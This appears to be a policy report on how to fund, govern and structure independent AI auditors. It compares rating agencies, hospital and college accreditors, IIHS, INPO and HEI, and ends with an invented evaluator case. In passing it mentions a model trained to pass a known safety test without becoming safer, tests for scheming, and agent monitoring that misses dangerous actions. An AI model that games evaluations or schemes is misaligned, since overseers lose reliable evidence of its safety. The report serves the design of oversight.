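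The collapse also left only four very large firms, which made officials more reluctant to destroy another one. In 2005 KPMG admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, but prosecutors let it avoid a conviction by paying $456 million and accepting supervision. If Illinois developers had only three qualified auditors to choose from, the state might hesitate to disqualify one.

Reputation had even less effect on the rating agencies' position in the market. Investors could not easily ignore discredited ratings, because many regulations and investment rules referred to them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) points out that such rules can keep ratings influential even if the ratings convey no information about risk. S&P later paid about $1.4 billion and Moody's about $864 million to settle government claims over their pre-crisis ratings, and both still dominate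 the industry.

Public criticism can still make auditors stricter. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* finds that ratings of the safer class of corporate bonds became 1.3 notches tougher between 2002 and 2007, after accounting scandals drew attention from investors and regulators. Mortgage ratings were failing during the same years, so any new caution was not applied to the products that brought in most of the growth. An AI evaluator might likewise be careful with a famous model and lax with a routine one that few outsiders would examine.

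### Ownership, payment and supervision as causes

The cases point to different causes:

| Case | Ownership | Payment | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P's higher ratings after 1974 | No change | Main cause | Little public oversight |
| Moody's higher ratings after 2000 | Probable cause of the change | Issuers rewarded leniency before and after | Little public oversight until 2006 |
| Mortgage ratings before 2008 | May have made Moody's worse, but S&P also failed | Strong cause | Strong cause |
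| Andersen's audits of Enron | No outside shareholders, but partners kept the profits | Strong cause | The profession largely policed itself |

Payment by the assessed company is the most consistent danger, since it appears in every row. It isn't enough to cause a failure by itself, because issuers paid Moody's for 30 years before it was listed, and in the last five of those years it was tougher than S&P. Ownership seems to have a real but smaller effect, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one company. Weak supervision let both problems continue. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports this reading, because it improved private auditors' reports by changing how they were paid and checking their work, without changing who owned them.

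Governments can also supervise auditing by doing some of it themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine American auditing systems in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) and found that public bodies were more involved where failures could badly hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, and information was sensitive or costly to verify. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, and that private firms audit governance and security under public oversight. They did not measure which systems worked best, so their study is better evidence of how governments divide the work than of how they should divide it.

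Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation, while the government would keep final approval of its standards. Given what happened in 2025 and 2026, its founders would also need to stagger board members' terms and limit the grounds for removing them.

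## The record of inspectors run as nonprofits

In the United States, nonprofits accredit hospitals and colleges, crash-test cars, inspect nuclear power stations and referee disputes over air pollution research. The non-distribution constraint stops all of them from paying profits to owners, but that alone has not made them all strict. One college accreditor lost its authority after colleges it had approved collapsed, while a nonprofit that crash-tests cars has pushed carmakers to redesign them.

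### Who runs the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission is a private nonprofit that accredits about 70 per cent of American hospitals, according to *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026). Its approval counts as proof that a hospital meets the safety conditions of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. A hospital that fails those conditions risks losing its Medicare income. According to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), accreditors typically charge the hospitals they inspect, and a hospital may choose a rival accreditor or a state inspection instead. Bond issuers can choose among rating agencies in much the same way.

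The professions and businesses that the Joint Commission inspects have a large say in running it. Its *Board of Commissioners* lists 21 voting members, including representatives of the American Hospital Association and four associations of doctors and dentists. Only seven are public or at-large members. In December 2024, the commission named a senior doctor at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania hospital group, as the board's chair (The Joint Commission, 2024). People who run hospitals know what to look for when inspecting one, but strict standards would also cost their own hospitals money.

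For decades the government could do little if the Joint Commission performed badly. *Medicare* (2004), a report by Congress's spending watchdog, GAO, found that a special legal status protected the Joint Commission's hospital accreditation programme. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, could put other accreditors on probation but not the Joint Commission. GAO reports that Congress later gave CMS the same authority over the Joint Commission as over other accreditors. Accreditors must now apply for renewed approval at least every six years, according to a Federal Register notice (2025).

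### How often its inspectors miss serious problems

Medicare had an unusually good way of checking its accreditors. State inspectors visited a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit and inspected them fully, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS compared the two reports. A deficiency counts as serious if it substantially limits a hospital's ability to give adequate care or harms patients' health and safety. Weak infection control is one example, and failing fire safety rules can be another.

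The results for the Joint Commission come from GAO for the earliest period and from CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) for the other two:

| Fiscal year | Hospitals re-inspected | Hospitals where the state found serious deficiencies | Of those, hospitals where the Joint Commission had missed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 (78%) |
| 2019 | 88 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
| 2020, until early March | 26 | 11 | 10 (91%) |

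These figures make the Joint Commission look worse than it probably is. For the recent years, CMS counted a hospital as missed if the accreditor overlooked even one of several serious deficiencies. Some problems may also have arisen after the accreditor left. The Joint Commission told GAO that its critics ignored problems its own inspectors had found and the hospital had fixed before state inspectors arrived. GAO also noted that the deficiencies amounted to only 2 per cent of the requirements state inspectors had checked.

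Even so, a miss rate of around four in five is hard to explain away. The Joint Commission announced its visits in advance during the earliest period and planned to stop in 2006, yet the later figures are no better. CMS changed how it counts misses, so the figures can't be compared precisely over time.

The same data allow a rough comparison of legal forms. DNV, one of the Joint Commission's rivals, is a commercial group owned by a Norwegian foundation. State inspectors re-inspected 16 DNV-accredited hospitals in 2019 and 2020 and found serious deficiencies at nine. DNV had missed some of these deficiencies at each of the nine. The sample is too small to rank the two accreditors, but it does not suggest that either form of ownership leads inspectors to catch most serious problems.

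### Whether accredited hospitals have better results

An accreditor could miss many violations and still make hospitals safer, if the prospect of an inspection led them to improve. A 2018 BMJ study looked for this effect at 4,400 American hospitals between 2014 and 2017. Private organisations had accredited 3,337 of them, including 2,847 by the Joint Commission, and state agencies inspected the other 1,063. The researchers followed more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over, adjusting for how ill they were.

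| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, in stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the study's preset threshold for statistical significance, and they were in opposite directions. The 0.4-point difference in medical deaths, or four lives per thousand patients, would matter a great deal if real, but the study could not establish that it was. Patients at Joint Commission hospitals did no better than those at hospitals with other private accreditors. Hospitals choose how they are inspected, so hidden differences between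 them could have masked a benefit or created a false one.

Pellegrini (2019) defended accreditation in a column for the American College of Surgeons, which has a seat on the Joint Commission's board. Of the 170 published articles with a statistical analysis that he counted, 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. But a count gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large one. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. Several of the favourable studies compared hospitals that followed the standards closely with hospitals that did not. Those comparisons are evidence that the standards describe good care, but they don't show that an inspector hired by the hospital enforces them well.

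Hospitals seem to give better care while inspectors are in the building. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of a surprise Joint Commission visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The 30-day death rate was 7.03 per cent for the inspection week and 7.21 per cent for the other weeks. In major teaching hospitals it fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. The improvement disappeared when the inspectors left, so hospitals were evidently capable of better care than they usually gave. An AI developer might also follow its safety procedures more carefully while an audit team is on site, so auditors have reason to sample records from other weeks.

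Kayfes compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, a nonprofit, with 97 accredited by DNV on 24 measures of safety and quality. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, at 11.1 per cent for the Joint Commission's hospitals and 11.7 per cent for DNV's. Chance alone would typically produce about one such result in 24 comparisons. The study did not adjust for other differences between the hospitals, so it cannot show that the choice of accreditor makes no difference. However, any large advantage for the Joint Commission's hospitals should have been visible.

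### Selling advice to the hospitals it inspects

The Joint Commission's affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, sells hospitals advice and training. The two share a chief executive, and a committee of the Joint Commission's board oversees the "firewall" that is supposed to separate the consulting from the inspections. Some accreditors' consultants offer mock inspections, which show a hospital what the real inspectors are likely to find. A hospital may learn a lot from a mock inspection, but an accreditor that then fails the hospital also shows that its own advice did not work.

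CMS worried about this conflict for years but did not find that nonprofit status removed it. Its 2026 rule describes accreditors as private bodies that make money by doing government work, although the largest accreditor is a nonprofit. When announcing the rule, CMS (2026) also complained that some facilities had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them over quality and safety.

The rule takes effect in June 2027. According to a press release from CMS (2026), it bans accreditors from running mock inspections for a facility before its first inspection, or in the 12 months before it is due for re-accreditation. It also requires unannounced visits. Accreditors can still sell advice at other times, so a hospital on a three-year cycle could be a client for about two years out of three. California's AB 1405 is stricter, because its rule against conflicting business ties applies regardless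 of when payment is made.

The new rule may also weaken the best evidence about accreditors. It phases out repeat inspections by the states and sends state inspectors to watch accreditors at work instead, according to the American Hospital Association. This spares hospitals a second inspection, and an observer can see why an inspector overlooks something. However, inspectors who know they are being watched will probably be more careful than usual. GAO raised that objection in 2004 to a trial in which observers accompanied the Joint Commission's inspectors. Anyone designing checks on AI auditors would learn more from repeating some audits blind than from watching auditors at work.

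### ACICS and the collapse of two college chains

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) was a nonprofit that mainly accredited for-profit colleges. American students can use federal grants and loans only at a college whose accreditor the Department of Education recognises. ACICS's approval was therefore worth billions of dollars a year to the colleges that paid its fees, and executives from those colleges held many of its council seats.

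Corinthian Colleges, a chain with about 100 campuses, closed the last of them in April 2015 after officials accused it of lying to students about their job prospects. ACICS had accredited many of those campuses and never withdrew its approval. ITT Technical Institute, another large chain that ACICS accredited, closed in September 2016. Two federal agencies had sued ITT by May 2015, but ACICS did not formally ask the chain to justify its accreditation until April 2016. The government later cancelled $3.9 billion in loans for 208,000 former ITT students, so taxpayers bore much of the cost.

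The Department of Education withdrew ACICS's recognition in 2016. A judge ruled in March 2018 that the department had not considered all the evidence, and Betsy DeVos, the education secretary, restored ACICS's recognition that year. In 2020, USA Today reporters found no sign of students or teachers at a South Dakota college that ACICS had accredited. The department withdrew recognition again in 2021 and rejected the final appeal in August 2022, more than seven years after Corinthian closed.

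Low graduation rates alone would not prove that ACICS's inspectors were lax, because for-profit colleges enrol many poor and older students, who are less likely to graduate wherever they study. But the students' backgrounds do not explain why ACICS kept approving colleges that faced well-documented accusations of deceiving those students. To withdraw approval, its council would have had to cut off a fee-paying member's federal aid and probably destroy the college, since few of these colleges could survive without that aid.

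Although ACICS was a nonprofit with no shares to buy, the colleges it accredited supplied its income and held its council seats, and they treated it as a service to themselves. Many people who propose licensing AI auditors expect the threat of losing a licence to keep auditors honest. The government acted on that threat against ACICS only after the damage was public, and litigation and a change of administration then delayed the result by six years.

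### Crash tests paid for by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a nonprofit that crashes cars in a laboratory in Virginia and publishes a rating for each model. Insurers founded it in 1959, fund it and supply its board. It has no legal power over carmakers, who can sell a badly rated car as long as it meets federal safety standards. IIHS influences carmakers because buyers can see the ratings and carmakers want to advertise good ones.

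Carmakers have repeatedly changed their designs to pass tests run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In 2012, IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested were rated acceptable or better, and manufacturers soon began strengthening that part of their cars. In 2016, IIHS and the federal road safety agency brokered a voluntary commitment by 20 carmakers to make automatic emergency brakes standard on nearly all new cars by 2022.

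IIHS's researchers have also compared its ratings with real crashes. They found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original side-impact test were 70 per cent less likely to die when another vehicle hit the driver's side than drivers of cars rated "poor". The researchers took account of factors such as the driver's age and the vehicle's weight, but they could not assign people to cars at random, and they had an interest in showing that their employer's tests work. Still, a difference this large is hard to attribute wholly to careful people choosing safe cars.

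Some carmakers have strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS was testing. In 2016, the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings in the driver-side corner test and ran the same test on the passenger side. Only one performed well enough to have earned a good rating there. IIHS added a passenger-side rating, and in 2021 it also made its side-impact test harder, after most cars could pass the old one. A developer could likewise train a model to pass a known safety evaluation without making it much safer in other situations. An evaluator needs money and freedom to keep changing its tests, and insurers have given IIHS both.

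IIHS can be strict because the auto insurers that fund it lose money when people crash. Carmakers can't cut its budget for giving a bad rating. Insurers' interests don't fully match the public's, since policy limits cap what an insurer pays for a death, and over time insurers can pass higher claims on to their customers. But no insurer gains when IIHS gives a dangerous car a good rating.

Few AI evaluators could copy this arrangement yet. Car insurers could use decades of claims to work out which crashes cost most, and American states generally require drivers to have insurance. Insurers of AI risks have far less data and a much smaller market.

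### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The companies that run American nuclear power stations founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO is a nonprofit funded by the operators, whose executives control its board. On paper, it has the same weakness as ACICS. Its findings are also secret, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, could refuse to release reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

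INPO inspects each station about every two years. Its teams include specialists borrowed from other operators, who know where a plant's staff might take shortcuts. INPO then grades the station from one to five and reports its findings to the company's chief executive.

Several pressures make a bad grade costly:

- INPO discusses the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so each one knows how the others are doing.
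- The operators' mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and takes its grades into account when it sets premiums.
- The NRC carries out its own inspections, publishes the results and can shut a station down.
- A serious accident anywhere could lead the public to turn against every reactor in the country.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called nuclear operators "hostages of each other". A nuclear operator has good reason to want other operators' faults found, whereas a college that paid ACICS lost little when another college cheated its students.

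Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania for years, but managers at the company that ran it did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC closed the station after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO had understood the problem well, but its warnings had more effect after the public regulator had closed the station.

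American reactors became much more reliable in INPO's first two decades. They produced about 56 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in the early 2000s, while emergency shutdowns and serious incidents fell sharply. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined, which left no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules during the same years. Both bodies also missed a major fault at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

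Secrecy may help INPO's inspectors, because plant staff can admit mistakes without fear of press coverage. But only a small group can use the findings or tell whether INPO has become lenient. This is tolerable because the NRC also inspects the plants and publishes what it finds. A confidential body for AI developers would serve the users and officials who need to read an evaluation only if a public inspector worked alongside it.

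AI developers also differ from the operators that founded INPO. Most of those operators had a regional monopoly and could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and may hope to win some from a rival after it has an accident. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent AI evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few frontier companies, and goodwill was only a small part of what made INPO effective.

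### A research institute with two opposed funders

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, funds and checks research on air pollution. Unlike the other four bodies, it judges evidence and does not inspect anyone. It began in 1980, when vehicle makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each distrusted the other's research on exhaust fumes. They agreed to split its core funding equally. Neither has a seat on its board, whose members come from science, law and public life.

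HEI divides the work between two committees:

1. The Research Committee decides which questions to study, chooses the scientists and follows their progress.
2. The scientists submit a final report, whatever they find.
3. The Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, examines the report's methods and conclusions.
4. HEI publishes the report together with the Review Committee's commentary, including any criticism.

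The separation matters because people who choose a study and spend years supporting it can become attached to its success. An AI evaluator of any legal form could create the same separation by asking a few outside specialists to review each report and publishing their comments beside it.

HEI's best-known work was a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The EPA relied heavily on the studies when it set new limits in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. Both research teams agreed to let HEI arrange an independent reanalysis.

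A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa checked the data against original records and repeated the calculations. It then tried other statistical models and asked whether something else, such as income or climate, could explain the results. The table shows how much higher the death rate was in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one:

| Study | Original result | HEI's reanalysis (2000) |
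|---|---|---|
| Harvard's study of six cities | 26% higher | 28% higher |
| American Cancer Society study | 17% higher | 18% higher |

The new team largely confirmed the original findings, but it also found that the link was stronger among people with less education and that sulphur dioxide appeared to be associated with deaths as well. Carmakers had helped pay for the work, and its result supported tighter pollution limits, which is good evidence that they did not control it.

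HEI has also published corrections that weakened earlier findings. In 2002, scientists working on a large study it had funded discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had inflated their estimates. The corrected effect of particles on daily deaths was about a third smaller. HEI had other teams rerun their own analyses and published the revised results the next year.

The reanalysis took about three years, so it arrived long after the EPA had set its limits. It also didn't end the dispute, and in 2018 the EPA itself proposed restricting its use of studies whose raw data were not public. An equal funding split works only while both funders want a neutral reviewer, because either could stop paying. A government could share the cost with frontier AI developers in the same way, but three years is far too long to wait for an evaluation of a model.

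### What the better records have in common

| | Who pays | Who sits on the board | Source of its power | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | Hospitals it accredits | Hospital and medical associations, with some public members | Access to Medicare payments | Misses many serious deficiencies; little clear benefit over state inspection |
| ACICS | Colleges it accredited | Largely people from those colleges | Access to federal student aid | Kept approving colleges accused of deceiving students |
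| IIHS | Car insurers | Insurance executives | Publicity and car buyers' choices | Prompted safer designs; its ratings track deaths |
| INPO | Operators it inspects | Nuclear executives | Peer pressure, insurance and a regulator behind it | Large improvement, with other likely causes |
| HEI | The EPA and vehicle makers | People independent of both | Both sides' agreement to use it | Both sides' money paid for findings that held up under review |

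All five are nonprofits, so legal form cannot explain why some did better than others. It may still have helped all of them a little. Finding out requires comparing nonprofits with companies that do the same job, and the hospital accreditors are the closest available comparison. They show no clear advantage for the nonprofit, although DNV is an imperfect example of a company because a foundation owns it. UL moved its testing from a nonprofit to a company in 2012, which would suit a before-and-after study like the one of Moody's if researchers could measure how strict UL's tests were.

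The payer's interest fits the pattern better. An inspector's strictness seems to depend on whether the people who fund it would suffer if it became lenient. Insurers want dangerous cars exposed, and HEI's two funders each want protection from a result biased towards the other. Hospitals and colleges mainly want to pass. The companies INPO inspects also pay for it, but each has a strong interest in the others' safety.

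Legal power over the inspected organisation does not guarantee strictness. The Joint Commission and ACICS could grant or deny access to federal money, yet they have weaker records than IIHS, which can't stop anyone from selling a car, and the weakest overall. When payments depend on approval, the organisation needs the certificate whether or not the inspection was any good, so it may prefer an easy inspection. Power seems more useful when a body separate from the inspector holds it and can check the facts itself, as the NRC does. Public bodies are sometimes less involved. Stein and colleagues describe how private auditors collect and judge the evidence on the security of radio devices, while the government judges the auditors.

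Another explanation is that some things are easier to inspect. IIHS measures the force on a crash dummy, and HEI's reviewers can recalculate a result. A college's honesty with its students and a hospital's everyday standard of care are much harder to measure. If that explains the difference, changing who pays would improve an AI evaluator's tests of a model's hacking ability more than its judgement of a developer's safety culture.

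Five cases cannot decide between these explanations. They are well known partly because they succeeded or failed conspicuously, and the kind of evidence for their results varies, so a different five might suggest another pattern. But they are enough to show that charitable status alone does not make an inspector strict. Auditors under Illinois's compulsory AI audit will be in much the same position as the Joint Commission, because their clients will choose them, pay them and need their report to comply with the law. Pooled funding would stop clients paying their auditors directly, and blind repeat audits would show how much the auditors miss, neither of which a nonprofit charter would do.

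## Choosing a structure for one evaluator, with numbers

Fernhill is an invented AI evaluator with 24 researchers and six operations staff. It costs $12 million a year to run, or $400,000 per person, and has $6 million in reserve. Four frontier developers want it to evaluate their models, and its founders must choose between a charity, a PBC and a paired structure. The laws and the other organisations in this example are real.

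### Whether a private body should do the work

Before they choose a legal form, the founders should ask whether a government tester ought to do the work instead. Stein and colleagues offer a three-step method for deciding, based on their comparison of nine auditing systems:

1. Judge how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the risks are severe or uncertain, the information is sensitive, or the developer's claims are costly to verify.
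2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could build them, given the number of audits.
3. Choose a suitable auditor, which may be a public body, a private auditor that a public body appoints, or a private auditor that the developer selects.

In civil aviation, which is at the critical end, public bodies help to design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. Stein and colleagues would let a developer choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.

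Under this method, Fernhill could run standard benchmark tests and audit a developer's governance, while a public body oversees its work. A public body, or an auditor it appoints, would use access to a model's internal workings to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. That body or auditor would probably also test for scheming, because the methods are new and the possible harm is severe.

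Governments often rely on private auditors because there are too many audits for officials to do, but that reason is weak here because only a few companies build frontier models. Staffing is a bigger obstacle. Stein and colleagues assume that up to a dozen auditors might have to gather evidence on a single threat, so Fernhill's 24 researchers could examine only two such threats at once. They roughly estimate that a public body in the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, based on a $25 billion industry in 2024, which has grown a great deal since.

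The method is untested, but it gives Fernhill a sensible starting point. Fernhill should offer the biological tests to a government tester and ask a public body to appoint it to run the scheming tests. If no public body is ready, Fernhill can run the scheming tests privately for now. The rest of the case assumes that this arrangement leaves enough work for 30 people.

### What each structure costs

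The decision tree in the Thomson Reuters Foundation guide starts with whether an organisation wants money from investors. It leads to a nonprofit if the answer is no, and it suggests a pair of entities if the organisation has both a charitable function and a private service to sell. An evaluator also has to consider whether its customers are the companies it reports on, which the tree leaves out.

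As a charity, Fernhill would rely on grants and charge nothing. It would need $12 million a year. Suppose one foundation gives $5 million of that. Developers would otherwise pay $10 million a year for the evaluations, so some donors may object to subsidising such rich companies. They would have more reason to object if the work were the annual audit that Illinois requires developers to buy.

As a PBC, Fernhill would charge each developer $2.5 million and earn $2 million from other clients. Each developer would supply 21 per cent of Fernhill's income, above the accountants' 15 per cent benchmark. To bring each share down to 15 per cent without cutting fees, Fernhill would need an income of $16.7 million, including $6.7 million from other clients. At $400,000 per person, it would need about 12 more staff to do the extra work. About 17 of its 42 staff would then work for clients that do not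 build frontier models.

Those other clients might be businesses that sell AI products to banks or hospitals. California gives them one reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence, according to the text of the act on GovBuddy. The state has yet to identify those standards, so Fernhill could not count on this demand in its first year. An income of $12 million would also only cover its costs and leave nothing for investors.

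In the pair, a nonprofit with 22 staff would evaluate the four developers free of charge and publish the results. It would own a company with eight staff that sells monitoring tools only to customers the nonprofit does not assess. If the company had 100 customers paying $50,000 each, it would make $1.8 million before tax and could pay the nonprofit about $1.4 million. The nonprofit would cost $9.1 million to run, including $300,000 for the extra lawyers, accountants and board meetings, so it would have to raise about $7.7 million in grants. We assume its largest donor gives $3 million of that.

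| | Charity | PBC | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the evaluating body | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Grants needed each year | $12 million | None | $7.7 million |
| Fees from the four developers | None | $10 million | None |
| Other sales | None | $2 million | $5 million, by the company |
| Largest payer's share of the evaluating body's income | 42% | 21% | 33% |

The pair would need $4.3 million less from donors each year than the charity, but it would do less evaluation. If four of the nonprofit's 22 staff handled operations, the other 18 would form three teams of six, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, so the nonprofit could not work inside all four developers at once. The company's sales would also take time to build. In the meantime, somebody would have to cover its costs of $3.2 million a year, and an investor who did so would want a share of the company.

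### When a major funder leaves

If the foundation stopped giving, the charity would lose $5 million a year, enough to pay for about 12 jobs. Its reserve would fill the gap for 14 months. Real evaluators and research groups can depend on large gifts too. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025. A gift that large lets a group plan ahead, but few other donors could replace it. Fernhill should ask its main donors for three-year commitments and a year's notice before they stop giving.

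The PBC would lose less money if one developer left, and its reserve could cover the $2.5 million gap for more than two years. But the other three developers would then each supply 26 per cent of its income, so it would depend more on each of them when its finances were weaker. The larger PBC, with an income of $16.7 million, would also exceed the limit, because each remaining developer's share would rise from 15 to 18 per cent.

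The pair's nonprofit could use its reserve to replace the $3 million from its largest donor for two years. Unlike the charity, it would also be tempted to allow sales to the four developers, which are among the most likely buyers of expensive monitoring tools, because one large contract could close the gap. If the nonprofit's board can waive the rule on customers by itself, it will probably come under pressure to do so in that year.

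These results depend heavily on the size of the largest gift. A charity that could find 12 donors giving $1 million each would be much safer than the PBC.

### When a finding angers a developer

Suppose Fernhill finds that a developer's monitoring missed most of the dangerous actions its AI agents took in a test, and the developer objects to Fernhill publishing this.

The charity has no fee to lose, but the developer can withdraw its access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models may lose access or face legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a legal "safe harbour" for evaluators. Without one, Fernhill should set aside some money for legal costs. It can also develop its methods on open models, which anyone can download, as Stein and colleagues advise,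 so that a dispute with one developer does not stop its research.

The PBC would lose the access and $2.5 million. If a second developer also left out of fear, its total loss would be $5 million, the same as the charity would lose if its largest donor left. But a donor is much less likely than a developer to leave because of a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors who work with several companies can spot patterns across them, so losing developers also makes the remaining work less useful.

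Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought the same organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. The pair's rule on customers follows this advice, but it does not protect the pair completely. If the company's tools monitor agents built on the four developers' models, the company needs access to those models. A developer could raise its prices or withdraw a feature the tools rely on, and the nonprofit would then receive a smaller dividend. The company can reduce this risk by making its tools work with several developers' models and buying access on standard public terms.

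### When a buyer makes an offer

Now suppose that a technology company which owns part of one of the developers offers $60 million for Fernhill.

The buyer cannot buy the charity itself, but it could offer a fair price for the charity's software and test questions. It might find it easier to hire the researchers. A signing bonus of $500,000 for each of the 24 researchers would cost $12 million, a fifth of its offer, and charity law would not prevent this.

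The PBC is much easier to buy. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* allows a company to sell all its assets if its board agrees and the holders of a majority of the shares approve. If the founders own 45 per cent of Fernhill, investors 35 per cent and other staff 20 per cent, the investors and staff could together outvote the founders. The staff would share $12 million, or more than $400,000 each on average, so the researchers who care most about independence would have a strong reason to vote for the sale. The board could refuse to sell the assets, but the buyer could then try to buy the shares from the shareholders unless an agreement restricted their sale.

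With a paired nonprofit and company, the buyer could offer to buy the company but not the nonprofit. The nonprofit should compare the price with the dividend it would give up. If its investments earned 4 per cent a year, it would need about $35 million to replace its annual dividend of $1.4 million. A higher offer could leave the nonprofit richer and free of a commercial subsidiary. The nonprofit should keep the Fernhill name and tests out of any sale by licensing them to the company from the start.

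According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation guide, such a licence can protect a mission because the nonprofit can charge higher royalties or end the licence if the company breaks its terms. Embrace, a nonprofit that developed a low-cost warmer for premature babies, moved its product work into a company in 2012 but kept the intellectual property. The company pays Embrace a royalty on every warmer it sells.

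### Which structure suits Fernhill

Fernhill should probably start as a charity if it wants mainly to publish evaluations and can get multi-year commitments from more than one large donor. It can add a company later, when a customer it does not assess wants to buy its tools. Converting a PBC into a charity is harder, because its investors would first have to give up or sell their shares.

A PBC makes more sense if Fernhill wants to sell the audits that Illinois requires. Donors have little reason to pay for that work, and confidential audits for developers could threaten a charity's tax exemption. But the founders should find some of the $6.7 million from other clients before they hire 30 people. With only the four developers and a few small clients, Fernhill would exceed the 15 per cent limit from the start.

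The pair is the weakest choice at the start. It would take eight people away from evaluation, and the $5 million in tool sales is the least certain figure in the case. If the company sold only half as much, it would lose $700,000 a year.

### Clauses that protect the mission

Each structure needs different protection because different people can weaken it. In the charity, the main danger is a board that chooses its own successors and loses interest in the mission. In the PBC it is the shareholders, and in the pair it may be anyone who works for both halves.

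| Subject | Charity | PBC | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats | An outside body appoints at least two directors, for fixed terms | Mission directors whom investors cannot appoint or remove | Each board has at least two directors with no interest in the other half |
| Veto over a sale | The directors appointed from outside must agree to any sale of the name or tests | An independent charity holds a special share and must agree to any sale | The nonprofit keeps most of the company's votes and owns the name and tests |
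| Staff shareholdings | No shares in developers that Fernhill assesses | The same rule, and a limit on shares held by those who approve reports | The same rule, and no shares in the company for the nonprofit's researchers |
| Publication | Every access agreement lets Fernhill publish its findings | The charter bans contracts that give a client a veto | The company cannot see or comment on draft reports |
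| Assets on closure | Bylaws name a charity to receive the tests and records | A charity receives a licence to the tests while the PBC is still healthy | Licences to the company end, and the nonprofit's assets go to another charity |

The special share is the most useful of these for the PBC. It needs no right to dividends. The charter would require its holder's consent before Fernhill sells itself, drops its PBC status or removes the ban on client vetoes. Under Delaware law, shareholders generally cannot cancel the special rights of a class of shares unless the holders of that class also vote for it. The independent charity holding the share must not depend on Fernhill's donors or investors, and it needs the right to see information before it decides.

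Limits on shareholdings are hard to apply because many experienced researchers used to work for a developer and still own its shares. Fernhill could ask them to sell. If they can't because the shares have no public market, it could keep them off that developer's evaluation. This works if one or two researchers are affected, but if ten of the 24 held shares in the same developer, Fernhill would struggle to form a team.

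A PBC's promise to give its tests to a charity when it closes is also weaker than it looks, because if the company fails, its creditors come before the charity. A licence granted years earlier is safer, although a bankruptcy court might still interfere with it.

### What an outsider should ask for

An insurer or official who plans to rely on Fernhill's reports can ask for documents in confidence, but a journalist will often have only public ones. Under any of the three structures, the most useful document is the agreement with the developer, because it sets out what Fernhill could examine and publish. An outsider should also ask how many evaluations in the past two years ended without a public report, and why.

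| Structure | Documents to ask for | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Developer agreements; directors' other jobs and investments; each payer's share of income, including free credits | A client can veto reports; nobody can name a report that a client disliked |
| Charity | Form 990; a list of donors with amounts; the largest grant agreement | One donor gives over a third and owns shares in a developer; funding runs out within a year |
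| PBC | Charter; shareholders with more than 5 per cent; latest statement on its public benefit | A mission director's seat is empty; an investor also owns part of a developer; managers' bonuses depend on keeping a client |
| Pair | Licences and service contracts between the halves; both boards' members; the company's customers | The company sells to a developer that the nonprofit assesses; one person signs for both sides |

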